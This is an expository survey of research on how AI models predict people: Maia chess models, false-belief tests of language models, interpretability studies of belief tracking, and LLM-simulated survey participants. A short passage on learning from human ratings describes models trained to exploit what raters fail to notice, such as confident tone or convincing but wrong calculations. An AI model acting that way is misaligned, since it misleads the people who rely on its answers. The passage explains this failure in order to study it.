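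*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks that learned to predict the next move in online chess games between people. Each network trained on 12 million games by players within a narrow range of skill. For each program, the table shows the best version's highest accuracy for any group of players.

| Program | Purpose | Human moves predicted |
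|---|---|---|
| Maia | Predict human moves | 52.9% |
| Leela | Win, after learning from self-play | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | Win, using search and expert rules | 41.1% |

Each Maia network predicted moves best for players near the level it had trained on. Weakening Stockfish did not have this effect. The strongest version tested predicted players of almost every level better than the weakened ones did, so an engine that plays as badly as a beginner does not necessarily make a beginner's mistakes. Letting Maia search through possible continuations before predicting a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

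*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia has no explicit account of how players think. The model's play still shows several known human biases. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine human and machine decisions, Maia's moves favour captures and checks over quieter moves, but they don't show people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

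The newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves in a different set of games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Maia predicts 51.6% of the same moves. GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicts 53.7%, but in this comparison it was also given the earlier moves of each game, while the original Maia was not. Maia learns mostly about players of a certain level, not individuals. *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training on one person's games adds 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000, the model without this extra training is often better.

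*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines a network trained only to predict the next character in written records of 16 million chess games. The records did not include the players' ratings, but a linear formula applied to the network's activity correctly classified players as weak or strong 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights.

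Karvonen then changed the network's estimate of the players' skill. After 20 random opening moves, the network won 16.7% of its games against a weak version of Stockfish, perhaps because such openings look like beginners' play. Raising the estimate increased this to 43.2%. In games with a normal start, lowering the estimate cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. This fits Andreas's account of text, since the network inferred how skilled the players were and that estimate influenced the moves it produced.

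### Predicting mistakes without making them

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model that learns from people's mistakes need not be limited to their level of ability, because predicting an error is different from making one. An actress who plays a bad chess player has to work out which bad moves the character would choose, and may play very well herself.

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who writes down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, only has to multiply. A model that sees the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes. Likewise, a scientist reports the results of an experiment after seeing them, whereas the model would have to predict them.

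In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested something very like the actress example with Maia-2, a single network that receives the player's rating along with the position. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They asked whether the low rating removes chess knowledge from the network's internal activity or only changes how the network uses it.

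The researchers checked for 172 concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Linear formulas could detect these in the network's activity with about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move. In new positions at the lowest ratings, the network chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the new layer only on activity produced at the highest ratings. A model can therefore predict a beginner's blunder while retaining the information needed to avoid it.

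Yudkowsky also claims that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters on the post objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to how well a particular system will do. They accepted the narrower claim that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This follows from the log loss, which can still be lowered while any error remains, but it does not show that a network will find the improvement.

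### Predicting people who plan

People often act on plans, but designers do not have to build a planning faculty into a system for it to predict what people do. Maia predicts the moves of chess players who think several moves ahead, and it does so more accurately without searching ahead than with it.

Maia's games were mostly quick ones, however, and predicting a longer plan may be different. A system predicting how a mathematician will solve a problem over two weeks cannot try every possible line of thought. It has to choose which steps are worth working out, and choosing well is a kind of planning. Training might produce this ability without anyone designing it, in which case people might not understand how it works.

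A system that simulates human planning need not plan better than people do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply to an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky, that such a system would contain a planner that might pursue its own goals. They point out that human planning is good but somewhat lazy, and that a predictor of people needs to reproduce only this. Working out what a person would do is also different from doing it. This answer is convincing for a system that only imitates people, but most language models are now trained further with a different aim.

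### Learning from human ratings

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, as Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* notes. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

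P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A reward model is a network whose only task is to predict what people will approve, so it is a model of people. If it scores answer 1 one point higher than answer 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 is 73%. With a lead of two points, the chance is 88%. The training program compares the prediction with the person's actual choice and adjusts the network to reduce the log loss, as in training on text.

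A reward model usually predicts the judgement of an average person because it is not told who is judging. Suppose half of the raters choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half choose it only 10% of the time. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, its best prediction is a 50% chance that a rater will choose the shorter answer, which gives an average loss of 1 bit per comparison.

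The developers next train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They often subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, as the designers of Diplodocus did for departures from human play. This training rewards the language model for using anything that reliably affects the raters' judgement, such as a confident tone or a long explanation if they prefer one. The model only has to learn which answer would score higher, not how likely the raters are to approve. In this it resembles the myopic agents studied by Richens and colleagues, whose choices reveal which option is better but not by how much.

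In the first stage of training, a language model has to predict common mistakes where people would make them, whereas the reward model used in the second stage has to predict which mistakes people will fail to notice. If raters regularly approve a convincing but wrong calculation, an accurate reward model gives it a high score, and the language model learns to produce more like it.

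## What language models compute when they track a person's beliefs

To predict what a finance reviewer who has not read the email about a larger budget will do, a system has to distinguish what the reviewer knows from what is true. Psychologists have a standard test of this ability, which became a popular test of language models in 2023. Researchers have since traced some of the computations behind the models' answers.

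### Early passes and failures

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Anyone who expects Sally to look in the basket must be tracking her belief, because the marble is no longer there. Children develop this ability between the ages of about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

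The psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. For the 2024 version of his study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives a higher figure for the older GPT-3.5 (93%, the level of a nine-year-old), probably because the tests differed in strictness.

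Tomer Ullman answered in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one classic task, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed to recognise that the person's belief would now be different. Ullman concluded that these models probably do not have a theory of mind. Pi and colleagues, whose work Keller and Eisenmann summarise, later found that many of the errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see what is in a transparent bag. In those cases, the model had mispredicted the person's belief because it missed what the bag's transparency implied.

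Sclar and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such failures with a program called ExploreToM. It builds stories from simple events, such as a character entering a room, moving an object or sending a message, and records who knows what. According to *OSCToM* (2026), the program then searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. On these, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the program selects stories that are hard for the model, the scores show that failures are easy to find but do not measure how often they occur in ordinary text. Adults also sometimes fail altered versions of these tests.

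### Scores of newer models

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer now pass the classic false-belief tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on the Sally-Anne stories, including second-order ones, where the model must work out what one character thinks another believes.

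The same study included fourteen new stories with changes like Ullman's. The models solved most of them but did poorly on two kinds of change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu will see it on returning. Every model failed this kind of story, and Claude described it in its reasoning as a "classic false belief task". On stories with transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. De Haan and colleagues think these stories require the reader to picture the scene. The models may instead recognise a familiar plot and give its usual answer. Two stories per change are too few to decide between these explanations.

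The study reproduces results from an older benchmark that show why a high false-belief score can be misleading. When OpenAI's o3-mini used more reasoning, its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on questions about characters with true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so the average stayed at 64%. The extra reasoning had mostly made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

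Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that verbs such as "thinks" make models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character even when the character's belief is true. We therefore cannot tell from test scores alone whether a model works out what a character has seen or responds to cues in the wording.

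### Reading and changing a model's activity

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Researchers use probes to find out what information a language model's internal activity contains. A probe is a simple formula, usually linear, that they train to read off one fact, such as whether a character knows about a change. If the probe works on new stories, the information is present, but the model may not be using it.

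Activation patching tests whether a model uses its internal representation of a person's beliefs when it answers. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. In a related method called steering, they add a fixed pattern to the activity and check which way the answer shifts.

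Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied probes and steering to Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. The researchers trained probes on each attention head to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

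Many attention heads showed whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. Some heads carried both facts, so the model had information about Noor's belief separate from its information about the milk. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that takes video input.

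The researchers then steered Mistral towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false". Its accuracy on false-belief questions doubled from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so steering improved its ability to tell the two versions apart. Steering towards random patterns had almost no effect. A second model, DeepSeek-7B, improved from 47% to 74% on false-belief questions, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering mainly shifted its answers towards false beliefs, much as extra reasoning did in o3-mini.

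### How a model looks up a belief

In 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues studied how prompts and further training affect such representations, and Herrmann and Levinstein set out the conditions a representation must meet to count as a belief, including that the model uses it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) object that such studies show what information is present, but not how a model gets from a story to an answer. They traced this process in three open models, including Llama-3-70B.

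The stories are simple. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when the question is what Bob believes it contains.

The model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label "second drink". When Carla and the cup appear in the question, their labels reach the last token of the prompt, and attention finds the place in the story where the same two labels are stored. This retrieves the label "second drink", which a further step uses to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

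The best evidence comes from an experiment that copied the model's activity between two versions of the story. In the other version, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied activity at the last token from this run into the run with beer and coffee. When they copied it after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the answer became "tea", so by then the activity contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. This is what one would expect if the copied activity meant "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

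If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, then when the model answers a question about Bob, a third lookback gives it access to what Carla did. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information this step retrieves.

All of these experiments used prompts that the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its failures. The restaurant stories also involve ignorance more than error, since Bob has no belief about the cup that could be false. However, Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism when the model read stories from BigToM, the collection Zhu and colleagues used, which includes false beliefs.

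### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A photograph taken before a truck drove away still shows the truck in its old place. It is out of date in much the same way as a person who did not see the truck leave, but it has no mind. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used this similarity to test whether models have machinery specifically for beliefs. They compared three kinds of prompt, mostly in the model Qwen2.5-14B:

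| Task | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before Bob moves the food truck | Alice sees Bob move it | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | The photographer takes the picture before the move | The photographer takes it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()` | `b = a` | What is `b[1]` after `a[1]` changes? |

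In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when the original changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes along with `a`. The belief and photograph tasks also had versions about dyed hair and a library book.

To answer, a model has to work out whether the belief, photograph or list is out of date, and then retrieve the right place or value. The researchers designed pairs of prompts to separate these two steps. In one prompt, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. Alice would go to Elm Avenue in both cases, but her belief is out of date only in the first. If an attention head signals "out of date", copying its output from the first run into the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the second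 prompt. Other pairs changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date.

Sahin and colleagues patched each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads separately and measured the effect on the answer. They found two largely separate groups: heads that signal whether something is out of date, which the paper calls divergence heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that retrieve the answer, mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads belonged to both groups in the belief task.

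The effects of the two groups roughly add up. When a pair of prompts differed in both respects, the sum of each head's effects in the two separate tests had a correlation of 0.98 with its effect on that pair. Gemma-2-27B, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern.

The same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects in the belief task had a correlation of 0.90 with those in the code task and 0.76 with those in the photograph task. The correlation between the photograph and code tasks was 0.85. These correlations were calculated with negative effects set to zero, which changes the results only slightly. If the model tracked beliefs with machinery devoted to minds, we would not expect such a close match between beliefs and Python lists.

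But the same heads could carry different signals in different tasks. For each task, the researchers calculated how the average output of 22 divergence heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They then added each difference to the heads' output in all three tasks and compared the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

The effects here are in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds of one answer against another by about 2.7. On belief prompts, the direction taken from other belief prompts shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2, and the one from code by 15.6. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

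| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph direction thus had a slightly larger effect on the belief task than the belief direction did, even though the researchers calculated the belief direction from the same prompts they tested it on, which should have given it an advantage. But the code direction had a large effect on the belief task and only a small one on the photograph task, so the tasks share a signal but are not interchangeable.

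### What the signal means

In the truck stories, the out-of-date location always comes first in the text, so a head that appears to signal "out of date" might only signal "the first location". Using programs instead of stories, the researchers could vary the two separately. The divergence heads' outputs were similar for two programs if both made a copy or neither did, and depended much less on the position of the item in question. Position seemed to matter more in a further test, so the researchers also compared prompts whose answers were in exactly the same place. Patching the heads still had at least about 90% of its usual effect.

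The heads also seemed to respond to whether a list was a copy even when the question was about an item that had not changed. The equivalent for beliefs would be a signal that Alice's information is old, whether or not she is wrong about this particular truck. Sahin and colleagues did not test for such a signal with stories.

The researchers tested how the signal leads to an answer. Normally, the retrieval heads attend more to the place Alice has in mind. When the researchers added or removed the difference between false and true beliefs in the residual stream just before those heads, the heads' attention moved to the other place. This suggests that the signal works as a pointer that directs later heads to a location, much like the labels in the lookback mechanism. Sahin and colleagues propose that the two findings describe parts of one process, in which the signal selects the old or the new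 version and a lookback retrieves it.

However, the pointer is only part of the explanation. This intervention switched the model's answer to the other place in 31% of the true-belief prompts and 5% of the false-belief prompts. Undoing its effect on what the retrieval heads search for reversed 58% of the shift on true-belief prompts and 21% on false-belief prompts. The rest of the shift must have reached the answer in other ways.

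The experiments also leave open whether models have additional mechanisms used only for beliefs. Finding shared heads does not rule this out, and the stories were simple enough that a model might solve them with a general template. The study did not cover desires, intentions, beliefs about other people's beliefs, or characters who receive several pieces of news in a row. Nor did it use the adversarial stories that GPT-4o failed on.

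Rivière and Jones found some independent support for the idea that belief tracking builds on more general abilities. They tested two families of models at successive stages of training. The models generally learned to keep track of the situation in a story before they could answer false-belief questions, and they remained better at tracking the situation.

### The comparison with the human brain

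Researchers usually interpret brain imaging as evidence that people, by contrast, have brain regions dedicated to thinking about minds. Two regions, the right temporoparietal junction and the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, are consistently more active when people reason about mental states than during closely matched control tasks. The temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, maps or signs, although some researchers have asked whether the photograph comparison really tests working memory.

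Sahin and colleagues report that activity in the temporoparietal junction reflects what a person believes but not whether the belief is true. Qwen's divergence heads do nearly the reverse. They indicate whether something is out of date but carry little information about the answer itself.

The two kinds of evidence are not fully comparable. Imaging shows where activity rises, while patching shows which components change an answer, and a brain region contains vastly more cells than a model has attention heads. Even so, a model can pass psychologists' test for an understanding of minds with a mechanism that works just as well for a copied list. That may be enough to predict the finance reviewer, because if they have not read the email, their idea of the budget is like an old copy.

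### Stating a belief and acting on it

A system that can identify what someone believes may still fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. Models from 2022 and 2023 often failed in this way. In BigToM results listed by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 identified false beliefs 69% of the time but predicted the resulting action only 19% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 98% and 81%. Both models predicted the action almost perfectly when the character's belief was true, so they tended to base their predictions on the true state of the world.

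In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to those people. They measure functional theory of mind by how much less reward an agent earns than it would by responding to its partner in the best possible way.

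Their simplest experiment used 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play scores, on average, 1 point per round less than the best response. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, Llama-2 70B was right 96.8% of the time. When asked to play, it scored 0.97 points per round less than the best response, barely better than chance. If it had always played the move that beats its own prediction, the gap would have been only 0.05.

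Playing each move equally often is the Nash equilibrium of this game, as the coin toss was in the corridor chase, but it gains nothing from a predictable opponent. The best language model in this test, Mixtral, lost 0.54 points per round, while a simple program that learned from the opponent's previous moves lost 0.08.

These models date from 2023. A more recent paper, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), turned false-belief stories into planning problems. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is not. It can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but it cannot tell anyone anything. For comparison, the same models read a story in which the goal had already been achieved and answered questions about who believed what. The table shows how often they succeeded on the 440 tasks that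 involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini had the best score on the questions and the worst on the planning tasks, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both. People who had passed two screening tasks planned better than the Claude and Gemini models but worse than GPT-5. Language models therefore don't inherently plan worse than they answer questions about beliefs, although a question-and-answer test can hide this gap in the models that have it. Even GPT-5's answers were a poor guide to its planning. It failed to produce the required beliefs in 27% of the tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly and in 18% of those whose questions it had answered correctly.

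Planning is harder in one respect, because a single plan has to achieve all the goals at once. But this test was easy in another, because the characters went wherever the model sent them. A purchasing assistant cannot make the reviewer open an email, but it can notice that the reviewer has not seen the new budget and attach it to the request. An assistant with only literal theory of mind would correctly predict that the reviewer would refuse, yet still submit the request without the budget.

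### From characters to users

The people in these tests are characters in a story or opponents in a game. An assistant must also infer its user's knowledge and traits, mainly from what the user writes. Training on prediction can produce such estimates, as it did in Andreas's encyclopedia network and Karvonen's chess network.

A user's messages are also text by a particular writer, so chat models probably represent their users in some form. But results from encyclopedia articles and chess games cannot show which user traits chat models represent or how strongly those traits affect the models' answers.

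An assistant must also keep its user's knowledge separate from everyone else's. Rivière and Jones found that Olmo2 13B, an open model, has trouble with this even in short stories. One character always knew where an object was, but the model's answers about that character varied with what the other character knew. An assistant with the same weakness might leave out information the user needs just because a colleague mentioned earlier in the conversation already has it.

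## How accurately language models predict human behaviour

Researchers have measured how well language models predict real people by comparing the models' predictions with the results of surveys and experiments, and with recordings of everyday life. A model's score on false-belief stories is a poor guide to this, because the characters do whatever their author decides. Accuracy depends heavily on what the model has to predict. Models forecast the average effect of a message on a thousand people fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting how one of those people will answer.

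### Simulated participants

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a message about vaccines would change people's intentions to get vaccinated. The researcher can use simulated participants, created by prompting a language model to answer as a human subject would. Each prompt gives a demographic profile, as in silicon sampling, followed by the message, the question and the possible answers. The researcher repeats this for many profiles, with and without the message. The difference between the two average answers is the predicted treatment effect, which the researcher compares with the effect measured in a real experiment.

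Simulated participants are cheap, but adding more of them doesn't correct a biased model. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 45% of people would answer yes and the model answers yes 50% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval contains the true figure in 81% of cases with 100 simulated answers but in only 11% with 1,000, because the interval is narrower and still centred near 50%.

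Two measures are common for comparing predicted and real effects. The correlation shows whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. The calibration slope shows how much the real effect rises, on average, when the predicted effect rises by one point. Suppose a company tries four changes to its purchase requests on many finance reviewers, who normally approve half of all requests. The table gives invented figures for the change in the approval rate, in percentage points.

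| Change to the request | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a second quote | +10 | +18 |
| Shorten the text | +4 | +8 |
| Thank the reviewer in advance | +2 | +3 |
| Mark the request "urgent" | −4 | −6 |

The correlation is above 0.99 because the model ranks the changes correctly and gets the relative sizes of their effects nearly right. But its predictions are one and a half to two times too large, so the slope is only 0.58. The company could rely on this model to choose the best change, but not to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost of a second quote.

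### Average effects in experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026) covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers who ran them had recorded their plans in advance, so they could not easily report only the results they liked. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

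Hou and Wang report a correlation of 0.85 between the model's forecasts and the actual results. The forecasts were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses so that some errors cancel. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the model's forecasts with the human ones gave better results than either alone. The model was broadly accurate across demographic groups, but somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

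The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have been recalling their results. It also remained high for predictions from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-4's training data may still have included similar earlier experiments, but human experts rely on those too.

GPT-4 exaggerated the effects. The calibration slope was 0.56, so when GPT-4 predicted an effect 10 points larger, the real effect was on average only 5.6 points larger. Bickley says the predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. However, when Hou and Wang reanalysed 1,678 comparisons from the same archive, GPT-4's estimate was larger than the human one in only 52.9% of cases, which is not clearly different from half. Both results can be true if GPT-4 exaggerates mainly when it predicts a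 large effect. Chance variation also makes many tiny human effects look larger than they are, which would hide some of the exaggeration.

The predictions were much less accurate for a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlation across their 606 effects was 0.39, which means the predictions accounted for only 15% of the variation (the square of the correlation), compared with 72% in the first archive. Pooled forecasts by experts were about as accurate as the model's, so the megastudies were probably just hard to predict.

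The ability to make such forecasts appeared quickly. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI forecasts of the results of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual results was 0.87 for forecasts by 119 experts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

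A model can also forecast an effect directly, without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, most of them randomised trials. The models predicted results that became public only after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. Forecasting the average effect in the other papers instead gave a median error of 0.082.

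Part of any such error comes from chance variation in the study's result, which no forecaster could predict. Vivalt subtracted this part for the forecasts where the data allowed it. The average squared error was then 0.015 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.032 for predicting the average of the other papers and 0.038 for always predicting no effect. The calibration slope was 0.86, much closer to 1 than GPT-4's, though the studies and the method differed. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges came close to that rate and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

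### How answers are distributed

A survey usually has to show what share of people choose each answer, rather than a single average effect. In a study that Hou and Wang summarise, Chapekis and colleagues simulated three recent questionnaires from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated shares were wrong by about 12 percentage points on average. If 60% of people gave an answer, a typical simulation would put the figure at 48% or 72%, so an error of this size can turn a majority into a minority. In another study, on several earlier Pew surveys, models' predictions were better than assuming that all answers were equally common or using historical averages.

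SimBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, brings together tasks that range from moral decisions to economic choices. Each task is a single, self-contained question, and the benchmark compares a model's answers with the distribution of answers from a human population. According to *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models often failed to reproduce how people respond on SimBench, as they had in earlier work on surveys and dialogue.

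An overall prediction can be correct even when it rests on large errors. In one of Hou and Wang's examples, 30% of one group and 70% of another, equally large group answer yes. A model that predicts 50% for both groups gets the total right but predicts no difference between them. In a second example, the true figure is again 50% and the simulation gives 52%. The simulation contains too many people from one group and also overestimates how often both groups say yes. Correcting only the mix of people makes the result worse, at 60%, because the two errors had nearly cancelled out.

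Bisbee and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they compared simulated participants with real respondents to the American National Election Studies. The average ratings were fairly close, but when the team fitted the same statistical models to both sets of answers, 48% of the simulated coefficients differed significantly from their human counterparts. A researcher using the simulated answers to study how opinions vary with people's characteristics would often have reached a different conclusion.

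### Replaying known experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) tested whether simulated participants reproduce well-known findings by repeating 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor. For example, a second quote might persuade reviewers only when a purchase is expensive. Hou and Wang reanalysed the data from these experiments and found that GPT-4's effect was larger than the human one in 68.4% of comparisons, a clearer exaggeration than in the survey experiments.

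Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe HumanStudy-Bench in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. The benchmark recreates 12 classic studies and tests 45 hypotheses, all supported by later human research. They tested ten language models with four kinds of prompt each, simulating 6,588 participants for every combination of model and prompt.

For each statistical test, the benchmark estimates how probable a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect are, first from the human results and then from the simulated ones. The agreement score is the probability that the two match:

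agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

where h stands for the human probabilities and a for the simulated ones. Suppose the human data make a positive effect 95% probable and no effect 5% probable. If the simulation gives 10% for a positive effect and 90% for none, the agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.14. A simulation that gave each possibility a third would score 0.33 on any such test. The overall scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, so the weakest combinations were barely more useful than that.

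Where the human study had found a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. One of the studies asks people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when the wording describes gains and the gamble when it describes losses, but the simulated participants often chose the certain outcome either way. In another study, students believed that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. The gap was 1.71 points among the real students and typically 0.63 in the simulations.

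More detailed prompts helped little. Telling a model to act as a human participant slightly lowered the agreement score on average, and adding demographic details raised it by 0.034. Also adding a life story made almost no difference on average, because it improved some results and worsened others.

These results are compatible with GPT-4's correlation of 0.85, although they look much worse. Liu and colleagues used laboratory tasks and games as well as survey-like questions, and several of the models they tested, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small versions built for low cost. A correlation can also be high even if a model gets the direction of many small effects wrong, as long as it gets the large ones right.

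### Groups of simulated people

In many social situations, unlike in surveys, people react to what others have just done. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models in such situations using SILICA, a benchmark in which copies of a language model play games with each other. SILICA covers five kinds of situation for which human results have been published.

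In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot gives each player 0.4 points. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 points, but a player always earns more by keeping a point than by contributing it. People start by contributing about half their points and give less as the game goes on.

In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed close enough to the human amount for Bin Tareaf to count them as equivalent, but none did by the end. The models also failed to match the human range of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A model can therefore match people's first move without matching their later ones. Each move in a repeated game is partly a response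 to earlier moves, so small errors can accumulate.

The results could also depend on trivial details. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told did so in 56 of 111.

Bin Tareaf also looked for signs that models were repeating the results of famous experiments from their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In a changed version, the second player receives 40 points for refusing, and so does better by rejecting any lower offer. Only one model set its minimum acceptable offer to match the new rule. Another used the minimum typical of people in the original game, which suggests that some apparent agreement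 with human behaviour comes from memorisation.

### Individual people

The invented purchase requests show why a model that predicts treatment effects well may still predict individuals badly. A second quote raises the approval rate from 50% to 60%, and a model could predict this effect perfectly from the two rates alone. But with only those rates, its best prediction for any particular reviewer who receives a second quote would be "approve", which is wrong 40% of the time. Without the quote, either prediction would be wrong half the time. Differences between reviewers average out in the treatment effect, but predicting each reviewer's decision more accurately requires information about those differences.

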